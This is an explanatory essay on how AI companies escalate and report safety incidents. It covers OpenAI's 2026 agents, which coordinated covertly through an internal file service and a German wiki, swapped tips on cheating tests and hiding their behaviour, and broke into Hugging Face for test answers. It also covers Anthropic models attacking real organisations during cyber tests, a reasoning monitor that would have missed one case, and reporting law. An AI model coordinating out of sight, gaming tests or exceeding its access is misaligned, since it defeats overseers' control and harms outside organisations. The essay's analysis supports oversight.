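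In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that some had received usable instructions. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) lists the newspaper's sources as current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, along with policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. The table separates what the sources said from what OpenAI has published or stated.

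| When | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI treats GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | OpenAI's system card |
| After release | Employees keep finding problematic answers | The Journal's report |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI lowers a risk rating for GPT-5 | The Journal's report |
| From summer 2025 | Hundreds of users ask about poisons and biological weapons, mostly poisons | The Journal's report. The share about poisons comes from OpenAI |
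| Not dated | OpenAI suspends the accounts and does not tell the authorities | The Journal's report |
| August 2026 | OpenAI treats new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna as High in biology and chemistry | OpenAI's system card |

The most serious allegation, about the rating, is also the least clear. According to The Decoder's summary, the Journal reported that OpenAI "downgraded GPT-5's risk rating", but the summary does not identify which rating. The published High rating is a level of capability. A company may also keep an internal rating of residual risk, which it can lower without changing its view of what the model can do.

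An internal rating of this second kind fits the documents better. OpenAI still treated new models as High a year later, so it hadn't abandoned the category or its safeguards. But those models are more capable than GPT-5, so their rating doesn't show what happened to GPT-5's. OpenAI's reply to the Journal, as Pearl and the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relay it, doesn't mention the rating. We therefore don't know which rating OpenAI lowered, though the company could easily clarify this.

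How bad the decision was depends on whether OpenAI lowered the capability rating or an estimate of residual risk. Lowering the capability rating would have removed OpenAI's own reason for requiring High safeguards while employees were still finding bad answers. Better filters might have justified a lower estimate of residual risk, but the bad answers should have counted as evidence against lowering it.

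The accounts also differ on dates. Pearl dates the users' questions to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder dates them from that summer onwards. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, dates the most disturbing exchanges to early 2026. The accounts are compatible if the questions began in the summer and the worst exchanges came later. In that case, OpenAI could not have considered the worst exchanges when it lowered the rating, though they might show that lowering it was wrong. The answers may also have come from one of GPT-5's successors.

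It is also unclear how often the safeguards failed. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports that they blocked most of the requests, whereas Antena 3 describes the models as working largely without restrictions, and neither gives a number. The number of users is also hard to interpret. If 500 people had each sent 20 such requests in a year, they would account for about one in 90 million of the requests ChatGPT handles, whereas the traffic example in the earlier sections assumed one in a million. Either dangerous requests are much rarer than that example assumed, or the hundreds of users are only those OpenAI noticed and investigated.

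OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company trains its models to refuse requests for help harming people, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. She also said OpenAI notifies the authorities when it believes a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. Federal law did not require a report. People familiar with similar conversations on rival chatbots could not tell whether the users were serious or testing the software's limits.

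A user asked about ricin, a highly toxic poison, and received detailed instructions. According to Antena 3, the user later stated an intention to kill their parents. Mediafax reports only that the user said something about killing them. OpenAI suspended the account but did not make a referral. If Antena 3 is right, the user stated an intention to kill two identifiable people after receiving instructions that might have helped, and it is difficult to see what more OpenAI needed to judge the threat credible under its standard. A stray or joking remark would be a weaker case, but a trained investigator should still have looked at it.

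It is doubtful that any of these people gained real uplift. Experts in biology and terrorism judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to the Journal, and employees thought a high school biology student could follow them. But scientists quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* stress that making a viable virus also takes equipment and repeated practical work. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots.

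This argument is stronger for viruses than for poisons, and most of the requests were about poisons. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told the Journal that AI could help a lone attacker with some biology training plan a small, targeted attack. Such an attack would fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so it would not by itself disprove the company's main safety claims about GPT-5.

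If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI detected the users and removed them, but apparently failed to then compare the models' harmful answers with the risk it had accepted at release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. That concern is legitimate, but it doesn't explain why a rating went down.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

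The third case began inside OpenAI's training and testing. The company was running many agents, which it meant to keep separate from one another and, in many cases, off the internet. Some began leaving notes for each other and cheating on their tasks. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test. The dates come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on the incident.

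| 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving notes on an internal file service, and some reach the internet without permission | An internal team, which noticed both around May 26 |
| About two months, including June | Agents use a German wiki as another message board | The wiki's moderators. OpenAI hasn't said when it found out |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an evaluation and to the notes | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
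| July 5–7 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the file service. They install fixes, and testing resumes | Incident responders |
| July 8–13 | Agents find a new way to leave notes, get back onto the internet and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it | The public |
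| July 19–21 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It tells Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 | Everyone |
| September 4–5 | Researchers publish their findings about the wiki, and OpenAI confirms the incident | Everyone |

Before the intrusion, OpenAI employees saw part of the problem in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. The employees who responded on June 27 worked out that the agents were using the file service as a message board. But according to OpenAI, on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. They treated the episode as a security fault in one piece of software.

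OpenAI's public accounts are not fully consistent on this point. Fortune (2026) reported in August, after executives had spoken about the incident, that OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and revoked the agents' ability to post them. The technical report is more believable because it is more detailed and less flattering to the company. Both accounts may be true if the engineers who installed the fixes understood more than their leaders did.

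The fixes addressed the routes the agents had used, but not their tendency to seek the answers to their tests. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and by the next day the agents had found a different way to leave notes. Some ran on a research model that was in training while the first message board was open, so it may well have learned the behaviour there. The fixes would have had a better chance of working if OpenAI had tested them against variations of the behaviour instead of the one version it had seen.

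OpenAI also didn't recognise the attack as its own agents' work when Hugging Face announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later the two companies compared their evidence and found that it matched. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

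Who found the problem first depends partly on how the problem is defined. OpenAI (2026) said in its July 21 statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, published by ITPro, relays a Reuters report in which anonymous sources said OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face published. The dates support a version between the two. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on July 19, but about different activity inside OpenAI's systems. By then, Hugging Face had already caught and disclosed the intrusion.

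The German wiki case was a failure of disclosure as well as recognition. DseWiki was a nearly dormant resource for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on it. Agents had used the site to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from people. When the moderators began deleting pages, one agent directed the others to a backup. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

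Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out, and the company has not said what it knew or when. The researchers noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had looked at the site, and they inferred that staff had shut the agents down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not cover executives.

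The wiki activity came before the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it has not been established that OpenAI knew about the activity by then. This matters for judging the company's July 28 update, in which it said it had found no other activity of similar severity or scale. The wiki let anyone edit its pages, so writing on it was not a break-in and the statement could be literally true. But if OpenAI already knew about the wiki activity, it had left out the closest known precedent. Representative Pat Ryan says that he and a colleague asked OpenAI about similar cases after the July intrusion, and that the company refused to answer.

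OpenAI's defence is that the industry has no standard for reporting such events. It told reporters that it was "past time" to define one and promised a framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A report could have warned other companies running similar tests and helped website owners look for the same signs, even though thousands of posts on an abandoned website do little direct damage and don't fit the usual categories of breach or injury. Days after OpenAI confirmed the incident, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more sites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without permission.

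The technical report attributes the July incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description is reasonable for the break-in, which was unprecedented in scale, but less convincing for the agents' coordination, which OpenAI's staff had seen repeatedly in the preceding weeks.

In their review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. But OpenAI set the terms and limited the review to roughly the week of the break-in, so it did not cover the June 27 decision to let the run continue, which only OpenAI's own report describes. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies for future access and have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it.

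OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It is writing severity-based escalation triggers for behaviours that include unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Under such rules, the June 27 discovery would have gone beyond the on-call staff. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for likely breaches of critical security boundaries might also have stopped the run, since the responders had not determined that it was a false alarm.

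### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding signs that models had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and on July 27 it notified its testing partner and the affected organisations. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

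Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its partner. The models attacked real organisations while looking for information hidden in a fictional one. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic had seen a warning.

Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the three incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Checking each test environment for an open connection before starting would have taken far less work, and Anthropic agrees that such checks could have prevented the incidents.

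The first search also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic changed its explanation too. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had apparently believed everything was simulated. It later concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. In the case that worries Anthropic most, involving Claude Mythos 5, researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model still took offensive actions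 and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic had reported milder forms of this recklessness in earlier system cards, but its pre-release audits gave no warning of anything so severe. Among other gaps, the audits had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has now added one. It also found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the situation as simulated. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

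The revised explanation shows a drawback of disclosing quickly. Anthropic says it based strong claims about what the models believed on a preliminary analysis because it wanted to publish soon. It was still right to publish within a week, but it could have reported the events and left the models' motives for later. The terms of its outside review also look better than OpenAI's. METR has an initial eight weeks, can examine transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and may speak to employees about confidential matters.

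Anthropic's search is good evidence that one company's disclosure can expose problems at another. If OpenAI had told other developers in June that its agents were getting onto the internet during tests, Anthropic might have found its open connection several weeks earlier.

### Different failures, and a biased sample

A better reporting line would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the decision-makers had already heard the testers' concerns. They needed a rule for when testers' concerns conflict with measurements. With GPT-5, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged and accepted the danger, and the later dispute was about whether real answers still matched what it had accepted. A published record of rating changes, with reasons, would have helped there. A better reporting line would have helped most with the agents, because several groups of employees each had part of the evidence and nobody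 combined it.

The speed of each correction seems to have depended on who could see the problem. Every ChatGPT user could see GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI began to reverse it within four days. Only a few employees saw the agents' notes, first in late May, and OpenAI discovered their link to the intrusion eight weeks later, on July 20. Only OpenAI's reviewers and the people who asked about poisons could see those answers, and the public learned of them after about a year. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but this one is plausible because complaints from millions of users are hard to ignore.

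These cases were included because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often escalation fails. Suppose a company escalates 200 findings a year and handles 190 of them properly. If the public hears about half of the ten failures but only one in a hundred of the successes, it will learn of about five failures and two successes. Most of the cases known to the public would then be failures, even though the company handled nearly all of its findings properly.

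Some successes do become public. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat behavioural problems like these as reasons to block a release. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny when it cancelled Astra, so the decision doesn't prove that it would have done the same without that scrutiny.

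The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because some failures never become public. Anthropic's January incident stayed hidden for seven months, and staff found it only because they were gathering files for someone else. A company that never searched its old transcripts would have had nothing to disclose and would have looked safer. To estimate how often escalation works, an auditor would need to pick findings at random from a company's records, before knowing how they ended, and trace what happened to each one.

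## When police and governments may or must be told

Much of what outsiders know about these cases comes from leaks, outside investigations or what the companies chose to publish. A company can also report directly to the authorities, and occasionally the law requires it. Reports about users rest on different evidence from reports about models, and usually go to different offices.

| | Referral about a user | Report about a model |
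|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does this person mean to hurt someone, and how soon? | What did the model or its safeguards do? |
| Who receives it | Police | A regulator or emergency office |
| If the model refused to help | A referral may still be right | Usually nothing to report |
| If the user meant no harm | Nothing to report | The failure may still matter |
| Position in the United States | Allowed in an emergency, but no general duty | Required in California for a few kinds of incident |

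### The Tumbler Ridge account

The best-documented dispute about a referral concerns a mass shooting. According to the Canadian authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself.

Eight months earlier, she had described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs months before a deadly school shooting*. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police.

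O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's standard for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria with the help of mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, because a user may be about to commit violence without mentioning the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria.

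The old standard required a threat to be both credible and imminent. One of the lawsuits over the shooting alleges that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people. That is compatible with O'Leary's account if the investigators thought the threat was credible but not imminent. It may not have been imminent in June 2025, since the attack was eight months away.

A ban is a poor response to a threat of that kind because it ends the conversation in which the company might have seen the plan become more definite. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed it. The company found the account only after her name became public. If OpenAI had told the police in June, they would at least have known about her after the ban.

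OpenAI seems to have loosened its criteria before the shooting, since O'Leary dates the work with the experts to several months before her letter. If so, the company already had a banned account on file that met the new criteria. The letter doesn't mention any search for such accounts. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons in the last year* that in March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. A company should recheck old cases whenever it changes its criteria, without waiting for a minister to ask, just as it would run an old jailbreak against a new filter. Rechecking banned accounts would also take less work than rechecking conversations, since there are far fewer of them.

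meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols by April. That should let someone outside the company check the standard, though checking how staff apply it would also require reading a sample of the cases.

### What the lawsuits allege

Seven families of people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Thirty students, teachers and others who had been at the school sued on September 2. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) reports a new allegation in the September complaints that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police, but the company's global affairs team overruled them. That team handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane.

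OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that Lehane took no part in the decision and that the investigators report to Kwon. The plaintiffs make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. So the public record doesn't establish who made the decision. If OpenAI kept a dated note of who recommended what and who decided, the court could settle the point quickly.

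The government of British Columbia and the local school district also sued OpenAI on September 21. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, they accuse the company of negligence, selling a defective product and aiding and abetting the attack, and they want it to pay for a new school. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting' school shooter* reports that the complaint also criticizes OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, for telling ChatGPT to assume users have good intentions.

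The province asserts in its complaint that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting. It might have, depending on what the police would have done with the information eight months before the attack. OpenAI gave the conversations to the police after the shooting but has refused to show them to provincial officials, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

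### Permission without a duty

Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law and would have broken no American law if the events had happened in the United States. The American Stored Communications Act generally forbids communication services from giving customers' messages to the government. An exception allows, but does not require, a company to disclose them when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". This wording implies imminence, so a company that referred every credible but distant threat might have trouble justifying some of those referrals under the exception.

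American companies that learn of child abuse material on their services must report it to a national clearing house, which passes the reports to the police. Large companies face fines of up to $850,000 if they don't. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Van Dort suggests a similar system for serious threats, with a tipline and a group of experts to decide which reports go to the police. She also points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to tell the authorities promptly about suspected threats to life or safety.

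Independent experts would have helped with Tumbler Ridge, where the company was divided. But the comparison with child abuse material is limited, because an abusive image is illegal whatever the sender intended, while a description of a shooting may be a threat, a short story or a way of coping with a frightening thought. The American law also applies only to material a company knows about and does not require it to search. If lawmakers copied that rule for threats, a company could reduce its duties by reviewing fewer conversations.

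Canada may legislate first with Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed* (2026). One advocate quoted in the article thinks the bill's effectiveness will depend on details that lawmakers have yet to settle. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital safety bill* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses on November 19.

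### From about 30 referrals a year to 200 in a quarter

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company now decides whether to refer a user to the police. Automated systems flag an account, and trained reviewers read the conversation in context. They pass the more serious cases to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The risk must still be both imminent and credible, but the user no longer has to state the plan explicitly.

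OpenAI's referrals have risen steeply. The company used to refer 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some staff wanted more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, 27 to 53 times the old figure.

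Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that readers can learn little from that number. OpenAI didn't say which countries' police received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how many users they came from. Referrals could have risen because of looser criteria, better detection, more users or fear of another lawsuit. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing any of the missing figures. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found a real danger, if they are willing to tell OpenAI what they found.

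A looser standard catches more people who are dangerous but also sends the police to more people who are harmless. Suppose reviewers examine 20,000 flagged accounts in one quarter, and 50 of them belong to people who will attack someone.

| | Dangerous people referred | Harmless people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Strict standard (refers 80% of the dangerous, 1% of the harmless) | 40 | about 200 |
| Looser standard (refers 90% and 5%) | 45 | about 1,000 |

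The looser standard catches five more attackers and refers about 800 more harmless people, or 160 for each extra attacker. Whether that is justified depends on what a referral leads to. Phone calls to 160 people are a small burden if they prevent a school shooting, but 160 visits by armed officers might get somebody killed. Van Dort says OpenAI raised a similar concern after Tumbler Ridge, and accepts that a police visit can startle people and make things worse.

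Privacy is the other objection. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, including violent thoughts they don't intend to act on. If they expect to be reported, some will stop, and the chatbot can't then calm them down or direct them to help. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is. The privacy concern is a good reason to refer few people and publish the criteria, but a weak reason for staying silent when trained investigators believe a particular person is dangerous.

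A referral can have serious consequences for the person reported, as in one case that OpenAI cites as a success. According to a news report relayed by Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, where the authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer says OpenAI handed over only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that's true, the investigators couldn't see whether he or ChatGPT had first raised the idea. A company that makes a referral should send both sides of the relevant conversation.

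### A request for a weapon with no target

The hypothetical reviewer's customer asked laboratory questions about growing a dangerous pathogen and got good answers, but he never threatened anyone. The standard OpenAI published in April is flexible enough to allow a referral in such a case, though its wording is better suited to someone who is angry with another person. A weapons project might take months, so the danger would become imminent only near the end, when stopping it is hardest. Some ChatGPT users who reportedly asked about poisons and biological weapons would have raised the same difficulty.

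A company can compare a possible gunman with a user who might release a pathogen by multiplying the chance of an attack by the number of people it would kill. If a user has a one-in-50 chance of killing five people with a gun, the expected number of deaths is 0.1. The expected number is the same for a user with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people with a pathogen. By this reasoning, a company should act on much weaker evidence when the weapon could kill more people.

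The calculation alone would justify too many referrals. If an attack could kill 100,000 people, a one-in-a-million suspicion could be enough to refer a virologist, and there are many virologists. So the company needs some evidence about the particular person. It could look at whether he has a plausible reason for the work, whether he hid his purpose after a refusal, and whether his questions progress towards a usable weapon. For biological and chemical weapons, these three criteria could replace the test of imminence. The reviewer should therefore send the customer's history to an investigator who understands biology before anyone decides whether to tell the police. Any referral should go to a specialist unit, since a local police officer is unlikely to know what the conversation means.

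Restricting a chatbot's answers is easier than reporting users to the police, because a company can do it without judging what anyone intends. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, even if their questions look harmless. For users of every age, it will give less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end chats with people who seem fixated on violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Such rules will sometimes frustrate a curious student.

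### California's four kinds of incident

A report about a model doesn't depend on what the user intended. The main American law on the subject is the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

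1. Somebody accesses, changes or steals the model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

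A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

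The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the first three kinds require somebody to have already suffered harm, so for those kinds the report can only warn of further harm.

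The second kind is also ambiguous. Suppose a model gives expert help with a chemical weapon and the attack kills three people. One could argue that the catastrophic risk has materialised, because the model gave the kind of help the law was written to address, or equally that it hasn't, because the definition refers to a risk of more than 50 casualties. A cautious company would report the attack, but an attorney general would struggle to punish a company that didn't.

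A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The fine is trivial for a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic, but a finding that it had concealed an incident would do more damage. Smaller developers also have a duty to report, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under that clause if they fail to report.

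### The same deception, reportable or not

The fourth kind of incident is the only one that doesn't require harm, and whether a developer must report it depends on where the deception happened. If a model disables a monitor and lies about it while writing ordinary code for the company, the developer may have to report it within 15 days, but the developer needn't report the same behavior in a test that staff built to see whether the model would do it.

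The exclusion is sensible because evaluators try to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to file a state report every time they succeeded would have a reason to write easier tests. A provoked failure is also weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, as the gap between GPT-5's deception rates in tests and in live use suggests.

But the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". If a model deceived its developer during a hacking test that wasn't designed to elicit deception, the exclusion wouldn't clearly apply. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking tests of that sort. OpenAI also replays conversations to look for any misbehaviour, including deception, and it's debatable whether that counts as an evaluation designed to elicit deception.

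The developer makes this judgement first, and it has an incentive to claim afterwards that the test was meant to provoke deception. It could remove most of the doubt by recording, before each evaluation, which behaviours it is trying to provoke. Any other serious behaviour would then fall outside the exclusion. The remaining condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, would still be open to considerable dispute.

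SB 53 partly addresses what happens inside the company. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. If a developer assesses the risk honestly, a pattern of deception in tests should appear in the summary. But the state receives only a summary, and the developer decides what to assess and how thoroughly. The law also requires the state to keep access to these reports narrow, and exempts them from the public records law.

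From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. Since three of the four kinds of incident require harm, the first edition could be very short even if a lot had gone wrong.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments largely matched its definitions to California's. The act gives companies less time than California does to report an incident, 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies.

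The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It counted several kinds of event as safety incidents if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no harm had occurred. One was the critical failure of a technical or administrative control, which might well have included a filter letting through help with a pathogen. The change simplified companies' duties, since they can now use much the same definitions in both states, but it removed the part of New York's bill most likely to produce a warning before anyone was injured.

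In the European Union, the AI Act has since August 2025 required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. The code of practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying, sets deadlines for the first report according to the harm:

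- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The European definition is wider than California's in that one death is enough, even if the AI led to it only indirectly, so a poisoning with a chatbot's help would count. Its cybersecurity category doesn't require an injury. A company whose agents break into another firm's systems might therefore have five days to report it in Europe, while in California the company would have to work out whether the agents had deceived it.

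### One known failure under three sets of rules

The invented customer described earlier got useful help by a method that the company's own testing had already found. The company suspended him, and as far as anyone knows, he never grew anything.

| | California | New York (from 2027) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company report the incident? | No | Probably not | No, not as a serious incident |
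| Could the regulator learn of it another way? | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Perhaps, through an updated risk report |
| If the customer had poisoned one person | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, within ten days |

Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and the model didn't deceive its developer. The only other kind of incident reportable under SB 53 is the second, which requires harm. Unless harm resulted, the company would not have to file an incident report with the state even after a thousand such conversations.

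Other parts of SB 53 do apply. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework, so it breaks the law if the framework promises a review when safeguards fail and the company skips that review. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It could violate this rule if it kept claiming that its filters reliably stop this kind of attack after seeing them fail repeatedly. Neither rule could be enforced until someone outside the company learned of the violation.

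Under the European rules, the AI Office could also learn of a problem from an updated risk report. Companies that follow the code give the office a report on each model's risks, and must update it when they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. One vague answer might not require an update, but a complete one could if the company had assumed that leaked answers would be vague.

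So officials are most likely to learn of this case through a rule about the company's reasons for the release. Such a rule is a good one because it catches a wrong estimate before anyone gets hurt. But a company that never recorded the failure rate it expected can say, after almost any number of failures, that nothing has undermined those reasons.

### Telling someone without being required to

The company could still tell someone voluntarily, and a government testing institute is the obvious choice, particularly if its own testers have attacked the same filters. Such institutes test several companies' models, so they can check whether the method works on others. They generally can't order a company to fix anything, which makes it easier for a company to tell them about a problem.

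The company could also warn rival developers about the method through the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. Information about the customer is more sensitive. He may already have moved to another company's model, as the operator of the platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case did. But he may also be a vaccine researcher, who would find it hard to get his name off a shared list of suspects. It seems reasonable to share the method with other developers and give the name only to the police.

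The White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, would help most in this case if it gave someone outside the company access to both the red-team files and the incident queue, because that person could notice that the same attack appears in both.

If the company does nothing, an employee can report the problem. SB 53 protects workers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. If the company punishes a worker who shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it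 would have taken the same action anyway.

Large developers must also offer these workers an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share the complaints with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a complaint with an executive accused in it.

The reviewer in the example probably has this protection. The microbiologist may not, because the law protects employees and she came in for only a week. She knows more than anyone about how the attack works, but a hired expert who hopes for another contract has little reason to raise concerns. A company could give her the same protection in her contract. The protected channels also don't include journalists, who told the public about the dispute over GPT-5's answers. It is also hard to show a "specific and substantial danger" from one conversation in which nobody got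 hurt. A reviewer who is unsure whether it qualifies would be wise to use the internal channel first, which requires only good faith.

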